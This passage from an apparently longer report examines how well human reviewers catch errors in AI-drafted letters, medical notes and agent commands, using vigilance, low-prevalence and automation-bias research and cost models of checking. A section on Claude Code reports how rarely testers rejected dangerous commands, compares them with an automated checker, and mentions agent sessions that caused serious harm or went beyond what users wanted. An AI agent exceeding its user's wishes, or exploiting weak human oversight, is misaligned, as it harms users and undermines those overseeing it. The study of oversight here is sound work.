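$$1-(1-c)^3$$

which is 95% for *c* = 0.63. The same thing happened with computer code. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports that individuals found 23% of planted errors and teams of three found 44%, whereas independence would give 54%. The likely reason is that people tend to miss the same errors. Even so, *Thinking is Bad* (2008) notes that almost all of the gain in spreadsheet teams came from the kinds of error that individuals find hardest.

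### What a reviewer needs to catch each kind

These results make more sense when errors are sorted by what it takes to see them:

| Kind of error | What the reviewer needs | Example | How often people caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible on the page | Attention to the wording | A misspelt medicine | Panko: 81% of simple spelling errors, 66% of harder ones. Medical Economics: at most 35% for the medicine |
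| Visible only beside the source | The source, and time to compare | A $1,000 deductible where the policy summary has $5,000 | Beck and colleagues: 82% of misspelt figures, 77% of figures from the wrong cell |
| Visible only to someone who knows the rule or the case | Training, or familiarity with this customer or patient | An emissions figure that covers only part of a company | Beck and colleagues: 31%. Schroter and colleagues: about 30% of major errors of method |
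| Omission | An idea of what should be there | A reply about nausea that doesn't ask about pregnancy | Medical Economics: 25% for the child's ketoacidosis. Aurigemma and Panko: 58% for a variable missing from a formula |

The percentages come from very different tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. The high rates for errors visible beside the source may not apply when reviewers have to open the source themselves. Beck and colleagues put the table on the same screen as the figure, so participants only had to look down. The insurer's reviewer has to open the policy summary, and she may not always do so. If she opens it for half of the letters and notices 77% of the wrong deductibles when she does, she catches 39% of all the wrong deductibles.

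### Omissions

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from conversations, says omissions may be especially hard to identify, partly because readers have to think of the missing item themselves. Panko likewise warns that people rarely detect omissions in spreadsheets.

In experiments, people miss many omissions, but it isn't clear that they miss more of them than of other serious errors. Anderson's spreadsheet users caught the missing variable more often than any other planted error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compiles the published figures on human reviewers of medical text. Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, a quarter to a third of each. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

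Automated checkers have a much clearer weakness in catching omissions. Fox and colleagues took accurate medical notes and made a flawed copy of each, either by removing one fact or by adding or altering one. A language model then rated both versions against a transcript of the consultation. The eight set-ups they tried varied whether the model had to look for missing facts as well as unsupported ones, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it was asked once or eight times. The model rated the flawed copy below the accurate note 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing. Guessing would give 50%. In practice a checker has only one version to rate, and in that case none of the eight set-ups usefully separated notes with omissions from complete ones.

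A model instructed to check whether the documents support every statement in a letter can catch an invented payment date but not a missing warning, because the letter contains no statement about the warning to check. This limitation weakens the case for replacing human reviewers with one plain-English instruction to a model.

Fox and colleagues had more success when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, instead of searching directly for what was missing. One version flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones, and another flagged 37% and 6.2%. Both catch rates are still low, and neither version worked well when a fact missing from one place appeared elsewhere in the note. The main tests used a model with its reasoning switched off to keep costs down, so their results probably understate what the best current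 checkers can do. A model from another company did better on single notes with an ordinary instruction, but it was also much worse at catching omissions than other errors.

How much this matters depends on how common omissions are, and estimates vary widely. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared published audits of AI-written medical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, but in their own audit of three commercial products the share was 23%. They argue that differences in what auditors count as an error could explain a gap this large. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors who used AI summaries of patient records reported missing information more often than invented information. Their reports may understate omissions, since doctors can only report the ones they notice.

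### Why fluent drafts are harder to judge

People often judge how carefully a piece of work was done by its surface details, such as spelling. If a letter misspells the customer's name, a sensible reader will also doubt the amounts in it. This works because a hurried or tired writer tends to make both kinds of mistake.

An invented example shows how much work this clue can save. Suppose clerks write the insurer's 1,000 daily letters, and 30 contain a wrong fact. Suppose also that 40% of those 30 contain a typo, compared with 10% of the other 970. Then 109 letters have a typo, and 12 of them also have a wrong fact. A reviewer who compares only those 109 with the file will check about 11% of the letters, including 40% of those with a wrong fact.

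If a language model writes the letters instead, with just as many wrong facts but no typos, the reviewer can no longer use typos to decide which letters to check. She is as capable as before, but if she picks 109 letters at random, she can expect to reach about three of the 30 defects.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes language models' text as fluent, plausible in context and often impossible to tell from an expert's. Sarah Preum, a researcher on the Dartmouth study of patient messages, said, "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one."

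The resulting errors can be hard to see even when they are serious. One of the AI summaries of patient records described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" where the record had "moderate". Either word would be plausible there, so a reviewer would have to check the record to catch the error. In their audit of AI-written notes, Fox and colleagues found a telephone consultation in which the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Most medical notes have such a section, so a reader who didn't know the consultation took place by telephone would have no reason to question it, and might be more suspicious if it were missing.

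*For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition, an older drafting technology, from 63.6% to 7.8%. Biro's doctors did far worse. Speech recognition often makes mistakes that don't fit the sentence, such as a wrong word that sounds like the right one, and a doctor who dictated the note knows what she said. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but the result suggests that review can work very well when the errors are easy to see and the reviewer already knows what the draft should contain.

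### What noticing costs

People therefore detect errors with little extra effort only when they would see them through ordinary reading, as with a garbled sentence or a letter that greets the wrong customer. The misspelt medicine shows that people miss some of these errors too.

Plausible errors cost more to catch. To find a wrong deductible, the reviewer has to open the policy summary for every letter, including the 970 sound ones. At half a minute each and 50 cents a minute, that comes to $250 a day. Some errors are visible only to an expert, and expertise is hard to teach. Beck's participants had the rules in front of them, and short training courses barely improved the BMJ referees' detection. To catch omissions, the reviewer has to work out what the letter should contain, which is a large part of the work of writing it. A thorough check therefore uses up much of the time that the automated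 draft saved.

The catch rate therefore depends on the drafting software as well as the reviewer. If $p_k$ is the share of defects that are of kind *k*, and $c_k$ is the reviewer's catch rate for that kind, her overall catch rate is

$$c = \sum_k p_k\, c_k$$

Suppose a program that extracts emissions figures makes 30 errors a day: ten wrong digits, ten figures from the wrong cell and ten that break the rules. At the catch rates Beck and colleagues measured, a reviewer catches 19 of them, or 63%. An improved version of the program makes only one wrong-digit error and one wrong-cell error a day, but still breaks the rules ten times. The reviewer now catches fewer than five of the 12 errors, or 39%. Only about seven errors get through each day instead of 11, but the reviewer's catch rate has fallen by more than a third. Her skill and effort haven't changed, but the program has stopped making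 most of the errors she was good at finding.

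## How routine approval weakens attention

In that example, the reviewer's skill and effort stayed the same while the program improved. In practice, both can decline when a person approves one sound draft after another. Psychologists have traced this decline to long periods of monitoring, to how rarely the thing people are looking for appears, and to automation that always behaves the same way. These effects probably occur together in an office, but they were found in different experiments and need different remedies.

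### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. Despite thorough training and every reason to try hard, they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem, and his 1948 clock experiment reproduced this decline in a laboratory. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research written with tank crews in mind.

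In many later experiments, the whole decline took 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. At a minute a letter, the insurer's reviewer would have read about 30 letters by the end of the decline, and on average only one would have contained a defect.

Her task is easier than Mackworth's in one respect, because a letter stays on the screen until she decides, whereas the signals in vigilance experiments soon disappear. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance experiments and reading medical scans. The vigilance decrement therefore probably matters most for monitoring, such as when a developer watches an agent's log scroll past.

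The decline in attention is steeper when items come faster, even if the same share of them contains a signal. Practice can prevent it. In a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider, the decline appeared in tasks that took deliberate effort, but not in tasks people had practised for several hundred trials until they became automatic. A reviewer may keep noticing misspelt names all day without effort, but comparing a deductible with the policy summary takes effort every time.

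Performance can be steady without being good, though. In some experiments, people monitored six to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed a fair number of signals throughout.

### Seeing less and objecting less

A reviewer who catches fewer defects may have become worse at telling bad letters from good ones. Or she may see as much as before but want more evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on perception, measures these separately. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell defective drafts from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence she needs before she rejects one. Both follow from the catch rate *c* and the share *f* of sound drafts that she wrongly rejects:

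$$\text{sensitivity} = z(c) - z(f) \qquad\qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(c) + z(f)\bigr]$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(98%) is about 2. The insurer's reviewer catches 60% of defective letters and wrongly rejects 2% of sound ones, which gives a sensitivity of 2.3.

Suppose her catch rate falls to 40% during a bad week, so she stops 12 defective letters a day instead of 18. If she has only become more reluctant to object, her false rejections will also fall, from 19 a day to about five. If they stay at 19, her sensitivity has dropped to 1.8, which means she has become worse at telling defective letters from good ones.

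A reviewer's manager needs to know whether she has grown reluctant to reject letters or has stopped noticing defects. If she is reluctant, reminding her of the consequences of missing a defect might help, although she will then reject more sound letters too. A reminder would do little if she no longer notices the defects, and she may instead need rest, more time or a clearer screen.

In vigilance experiments, false alarms usually decline along with correct detections. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the drop in detections often reflects a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, perhaps because people learn how rare signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to make out, items come quickly, or people have to hold something in memory. A reviewer might face this memory demand when she has to remember a figure while opening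 another window.

### Rare defects

Rarity makes people miss a larger share of what they are looking for, even when they aren't tired and can look for as long as they like. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures of luggage for forbidden objects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when the share of pictures containing such an object fell from 50% to 1%, the share of those objects that people missed quadrupled.

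Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in radiologists' everyday work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal caseload of 14 radiologists at a hospital, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

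The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%, compared with 20% in the clinic), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Evans and colleagues attribute the low-prevalence effect mainly to a stricter criterion. By their own figures, sensitivity may have fallen too, from about 1.8 in the laboratory to 1.4 in the clinic. If only the criterion had changed, false alarms in the clinic should have fallen to about 10%. This evidence is weak because it rests on only 50 healthy cases, and an earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not affect how well radiologists told sick patients from healthy ones. Besides lower prevalence,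 the clinic also had the interruptions and other patients of real work. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

People miss some targets because they stop looking too soon. When targets are rare, people inspect less of a picture before they answer "nothing there", according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* likewise describes searchers looking at fewer objects. People miss other targets because they get used to pressing "no" and press it before they have finished thinking. They can often correct these mistakes if the software lets them take back the last answer.

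People seem to miss a target more often when that particular kind of target is rare. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been less sure what the rarest items looked like. If the same holds for letters, a 3% defect rate is misleadingly reassuring, because it combines many kinds of error, and one kind, such as an invented payment date, might appear only once in several thousand letters.

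It often makes sense to demand more evidence for rare things. Evans and colleagues give the example of a flying saucer, which probably wasn't one. If a missed defect and a false rejection are equally bad, a reviewer should object only when what she sees is at least

$$\frac{1-d}{d}$$

times as likely in a defective letter as in a sound one, where *d* is the defect rate. At a defect rate of 50% this ratio is 1, and at 3% it is 32. But if a missed defect is also 32 times as bad as a false rejection, the right threshold goes back to 1. People's habits seem to follow how often they find something more closely than how much it matters, which is dangerous when defects are both rare and serious.

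The habit is also hard to break. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of countering it, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. False alarms also rose, as one would expect if the bursts mainly made people more willing to report a target.

### Automation that never changes

Complacency has a different cause, because a complacent person may not look at all. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated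 between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well, and the automation's reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the failures when they looked, but the steering and fuel tasks had taken their attention. The experiment compared constant reliability with varying reliability, so it doesn't show that people watch good automation less carefully than bad.

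In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. This describes the doctor with patients waiting and the developer in the middle of a project better than it describes the insurer's reviewer, who only reads letters. But an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Romeo and Conti (2025) in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, found that people over-relied on automation in single tasks too, and that this was more likely when it was harder to verify that the machine was right. Checking may be hard for the insurer's reviewer if she has to open several windows for each letter.

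### One dangerous command

Anthropic's August 2026 post on Claude Code contains the most direct evidence on approving an AI agent's actions. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed.

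The testers rejected the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated checker, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have been a poor backup for the checker. They rejected 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they missed most of the commands it wrongly allowed.

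Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Testers' attention seems to have declined, but the trial doesn't show whether the cause was a vigilance decrement, complacency, or a wish to finish. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

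The testers' low catch rate at the start is more striking than its later decline. If they had kept up the early rate throughout, they would have caught about 180 commands, still less than a fifth of what the checker blocked. Fifty routine prompts lowered the rate further, but most of the failure was there before the routine set in. Perhaps the testers had already formed a habit of approving in their own work.

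Developers at work may not do quite so badly. The code wasn't the testers' own, and they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. Someone who might lose a week's work has more reason to read a command before approving it. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the trial can't show whether a few people were careful throughout or nearly everyone was careful now and then. Anthropic chose the commands, makes the checker, and was explaining why the checker would become the default.

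The trial's results don't include how often the testers or the checker stopped harmless commands, so nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity or criterion. In an earlier test published by Anthropic, the checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, so it doesn't achieve its catch rate by blocking everything. But it also missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the checker was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, though the later trial suggests that few people are that careful.

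Data from real use point the same way. An AI model reviewed sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. The comparison is imperfect, since users chose their own mode and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was risky.

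Many developers have stopped reviewing individual actions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of its permission prompts. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because a developer may reject a sound plan in favor of another approach. But people evidently still read and object when they have a view on the draft's subject and objecting is often worthwhile. A plan also explains what the agent is trying to do, which a single command often doesn't.

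### Experts and wrong suggestions

Expertise gives reviewers some protection against a machine's wrong suggestions, but how much varies from study to study. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in May 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

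| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so the gap between the columns is larger than the harm from incorrect ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI was simulated, it erred much more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment also had no group that started with poor suggestions, so it can't show that the ten correct ones made the radiologists trusting. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, the quality of the first three figures made no difference.

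More recent experiments differ on whether experience protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. Dratsch's experts, by contrast, accepted many wrong suggestions. The difference may be partly chance, since each group in the aneurysm study contributed only 30 such readings. Readers may also find it easier to dismiss a mark on a particular blood vessel than a verdict on a whole image.

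More often, a reviewer faces the opposite problem: something is wrong and the machine has raised no alarm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. With the AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. So at least part of the drop came from looking less, not only from greater reluctance to contradict the machine. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

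### Recruiters with a better machine

If people pay less attention when they trust a machine, a more accurate machine might make them less useful. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and decided which candidates had strong enough maths skills for an interview. The applications came from survey data that included a maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

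Recruiters with the 85% AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75% AI, spent less time on each application and opened fewer of its sections. They were also slightly less accurate, but this difference was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua weighted each interview decision by how confident the recruiter felt. The HBS AI Institute, in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026), calls the results "clear and striking", which fits the findings on effort better than the one on accuracy.

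Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time if nobody had changed its recommendations. On these figures, the recruiters' main fault was changing too many good recommendations, and a less attentive reviewer who changed fewer would have done better. Collins also notes that the instructions described the stronger AI in more favourable terms, as well as giving a different percentage, so the wording alone might have made people relax. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

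Dell’Acqua's mathematical model helps to explain how effort can fall without much change in the result. A candidate is suitable with probability *p*, and the machine gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. After seeing the score, the recruiter puts the chance that the candidate is suitable at

$$P = \frac{s^{a-1}\,p}{s^{a-1}\,p + (1-s)^{a-1}(1-p)}$$

where *a* is the machine's precision. At *a* = 1 the score is worthless, and the higher *a* is, the closer *P* tends to be to 0 or 1. The recruiter can find out the truth by making an effort that costs her *C*, measured against a value of 1 for a correct decision. She makes the effort only if *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, and otherwise goes along with the machine.

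If *p* is one half and *C* is 0.2, the recruiter checks 60% of candidates when the machine is right 75% of the time, and 4.0% of the final decisions are wrong. When the machine is right 85% of the time, she checks only 32%, about half as many, and 4.1% of the final decisions are wrong.

In the model, a recruiter with a worthless machine would check every candidate and never make a mistake. Real recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so the model overstates what human effort achieves and how much is lost when people relax. Its central idea, that people who trust a machine more will check it less and can be reasonable in doing so, still seems right.

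### Economy or complacency

When most drafts are sound, a high approval rate is weak evidence of how well a reviewer works, because good and bad reviewers approve nearly the same share. A reviewer who skims the safe-looking drafts may be using her time well. With a 60% catch rate, the insurer's reviewer approves about 963 letters a day. If she caught only 13.6% of defects, like the Claude Code testers, and still wrongly rejected 2% of sound letters, she would approve about 977. A manager could easily assume that the software had produced fewer defects that day.

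The time she spends doesn't settle it either. Opening the policy summary for one letter in ten can be sensible if she picks the letters where a mistake is most likely, but not if she picks them at random.

The catch rate on defective drafts distinguishes a reviewer who is sensibly saving effort from one who has become complacent. An ordinary approval log isn't enough to calculate this rate, so someone has to know independently which drafts were defective, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands and Evans and colleagues did with their old mammograms. If a reviewer checks less and her catch rate doesn't fall, she was finding few defects with the checks she dropped.

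A falling catch rate is a warning, but it doesn't prove complacency, because the drafts may also have improved. In the recruiter example, the share of the machine's errors that the recruiter corrects drops from 84% to 73% when the machine gets better, but about as many errors remain as before. It also matters whom a mistake harms. The recruiter in the model weighs her own effort against her own reward, whereas an insurer's customers are harmed by defects that have no consequences for the reviewer.

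By this standard, the Claude Code testers may have acted reasonably, since they had nothing at stake. On a real machine, letting through 86% of clearly dangerous commands to save time would be very hard to defend.

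## How much checking is worth its cost

Whether a reviewer should skim depends on how long a proper check takes and how much harm a missed defect does. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a method for calculating how long the reviewer should look. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

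### When to stop looking

Lijo's model needs four numbers. The defect rate is *q*. If a draft has a defect, the reviewer needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. Repairing it takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs somebody *c* minutes later on. (In earlier formulas, *c* was the catch rate.)

For the insurer, *q* is 3%. Suppose a letter takes ten minutes to correct, and a wrong letter takes ten hours to sort out once a customer has it, so *R* is 10 minutes and *c* is 600 minutes. Suppose also that κ is 5 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the policy summary and the claim file separately.

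If she checks a defective letter for *V* minutes, her chance of finding the defect is

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

Lijo takes this formula from Koopman's work on search methods, done for the US Navy in the 1940s. It assumes that a reviewer who hasn't found the defect yet is as likely to find it in the next minute as she was in the first. If κ is 5 minutes, she finds 18% of defects within one minute, 63% within five and 86% within ten.

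She spends *V* minutes on every letter, good or bad. A defective letter costs a further *R* minutes if she finds the defect and *c* minutes if she doesn't. The average total is therefore

$$T(V) = V + q\,\bigl[s(V)\,R + (1-s(V))\,c\bigr]$$

Each defect she finds saves *c* − *R* minutes, which is 590 for the insurer. After *V* minutes of checking, the saving from each further minute is about

$$\frac{q\,(c-R)}{\kappa}\,e^{-V/\kappa}$$

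At the start this comes to 3.5 minutes saved for each minute spent, so checking clearly pays. The saving shrinks as she reads on, because she would probably have found a defect by now if there were one. She should stop when another minute of checking saves only a minute, which happens at

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

Here *q*† is the break-even defect rate. Below it, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. The insurer's break-even rate is 5/590, or 0.85%. Since 3% of its letters are defective, the reviewer should check each one for about 6.3 minutes. She will then catch 72% of the defective letters and miss about 8.5 defective letters in every 1,000 letters she reads.

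Now suppose that the insurer makes checking easier, for instance by showing the policy summary beside the letter, and κ falls to one minute:

| | No checking | κ = 5 minutes | κ = 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even defect rate | – | 0.85% | 0.17% |
| Best checking time per letter | – | 6.3 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Missed defects per 1,000 letters | 30 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Average total cost per letter | 18 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

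Making letters easier to check reduces both checking time and missed defects. At 1,000 letters a day, the insurer needs about 48 hours of checking instead of 105, and a fifth as many defective letters reach customers.

The reviewer in the earlier example caught 60% of defects when she spent one minute on each letter, which gives a κ of about 1.1. By Lijo's formula, she should spend three minutes on each letter. She would then miss about two defective letters a day instead of 12.

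Easier checking doesn't always shorten the review. If only 1% of letters were defective, reducing κ from five minutes to one would raise the best checking time from 0.8 minutes to 1.8, because checking that was barely worthwhile before would now justify more time. The total cost would still fall by half.

### What better drafts change

Lijo's most surprising result concerns better drafting software. A reviewer who checks for the best amount of time leaves a share *q*†/*q* of the defects unfound. The share of all letters that go out with a defect is therefore

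$$q \times \frac{q^\dagger}{q} = q^\dagger$$

which doesn't depend on *q*. If the insurer's software improves and the defect rate falls from 3% to 2%, the reviewer should cut her checking from 6.3 minutes a letter to 4.3. Customers will still receive 8.5 defective letters in every 1,000. Her catch rate will drop from 72% to 58%, which may look like complacency but is the right response to better drafts.

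Customers benefit only when the defect rate falls below 0.85%. At 0.5%, for example, the reviewer should stop checking, and five defective letters in every 1,000 go out.

The time saved also depends on the ratio between the old and new defect rates, not the difference. Each tenfold fall saves about 2.3κ minutes of checking, as long as checking is still worthwhile. Where the break-even rate is below 0.1%, going from 99% to 99.9% sound drafts saves the reviewer as much time as going from 90% to 99%, though it seems a far smaller improvement.

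### The cost of trusting too much

All of this assumes the reviewer knows how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose she believes 1% of letters are defective when the true rate is 3%, as can easily happen after a long run of sound drafts. With κ at 5 minutes, she checks each letter for 0.8 minutes instead of 6.3. She also makes fewer repairs, so she spends 5.7 fewer minutes on each letter in total.

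Her manager will probably be pleased, but the insurer loses 4.5 minutes a letter overall, or 75 hours a day. About 25 defective letters in every 1,000 now reach customers instead of 8.5, and the extra ones take up an average of 10.2 minutes of the insurer's time for each letter it sends.

In general, a reviewer who underestimates the defect rate by a factor of *m*, but still does some checking, adds

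$$\kappa\,(m - 1 - \ln m)$$

minutes to the total cost of each draft. Too much suspicion also wastes time, but less of it. If the insurer's reviewer believed that 9% of letters were defective, she would check for too long and lose 2.2 minutes a letter. For a tenfold mistake, the loss is 6.7κ for a reviewer who trusts too much and 1.4κ for one who trusts too little.

These amounts depend on the formula for *s*(*V*), but Lijo proves that for any relation between checking time and detection, a lower believed defect rate never makes it worthwhile to check for longer.

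Something similar may have happened to consultants in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that Lijo reanalyses. The task looked like ordinary consulting work, but GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 consultants, so the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. This doesn't prove that they trusted GPT-4 too much. They may have felt that little depended on the answer, and then even someone who knew how often GPT-4 was wrong might have checked little.

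### Showing that checking can stop

Factories have used a similar break-even rule for decades. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) explains that the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed dividing the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and none if it is below. Deming's rule has no option in between because it assumes inspection has a fixed cost and gives a reliable answer, whereas Lijo's reviewer can spend more or less time looking.

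Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. Papadakis, a specialist in industrial inspection, examined several manufacturing cases and found that some factories still could not stop after a long time and would have to keep inspecting everything indefinitely.

An insurer that hopes to stop checking has to show that its defect rate is below *q*†. It can do so by auditing a random sample of letters, thoroughly enough to find any defect. If the true rate were exactly *q*†, the chance of finding *k* clean letters in a row would be (1 − *q*†)^*k*. For 95% confidence, the insurer needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires

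$$k \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-q^\dagger)} \approx \frac{3}{q^\dagger}$$

clean audits and no defects. At a break-even rate of 0.85%, that is 352 letters.

An ordinary review misses more than a quarter of the defects, so it is not good enough for the audit. With κ at 5 minutes, an auditor would need about 23 minutes per letter to find 99% of the defects. The audit would take 135 hours, which is not much more than the 105 hours the insurer spends on checking every day, but an office that sends ten letters a day would have to audit every letter for seven weeks.

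However, good software can easily fail this test. If the true defect rate were half the break-even rate, the insurer would be right to stop checking, but it would have only a 22% chance of drawing 352 letters without a defect. If it found a defect, it would need a larger sample. The result also applies only to the kind of letter in the sample. Deming's rule assumes a stable process, so the insurer would be wise to repeat the audit whenever the drafting software changes.

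When checking is easier, the insurer needs more audits before it can stop, because the break-even rate is lower. If κ were one minute, it would need 1,766 clean letters. It would also have less reason to stop, since each check would take much less time.

### How review time limits the speed-up

Even a perfect drafting system can't make work arbitrarily fast if someone reviews every draft. Suppose a task takes *H* minutes by hand. With the system, a worker spends *P* minutes explaining the task, *L* minutes waiting and *V* minutes checking. The speed-up can't be greater than

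$$\frac{H}{P+L+V}$$

Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole job.

Checking limits how much time AI drafts can save in professional work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had AI models do tasks that experienced professionals had drawn from their own jobs, such as preparing slides or spreadsheets. On 220 of these tasks, the professionals took 404 minutes on average, and expert graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's work. If checking takes that long, using AI is less than four times as fast as doing the task without it, even when the draft is instant and needs no changes. GPT-5 produced its drafts about 90 times as fast as the professionals, and OpenAI's announcement described the best models as roughly 100 times faster than experts.

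That figure leaves out the review. The graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the professional's work 39% of the time. If a professional reviews each draft and redoes the task from scratch whenever the draft isn't better, the speed-up is

$$\frac{404}{4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404} = 1.12$$

This is too pessimistic, because some failed drafts need only small repairs. If none needed any repair, the speed-up would be 404/113.5, or about 3.6. Lijo concludes that the true speed-up for GPT-5 is between the two figures.

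Better models can bring the speedup closer to the ceiling but not above it. GPT-5.5, a later model, beat or matched the professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. If a professional accepted all of those drafts and redid the rest, the work would go about 2.4 times as fast, even with instant drafting. With flawless drafts, it would go 3.7 times as fast.

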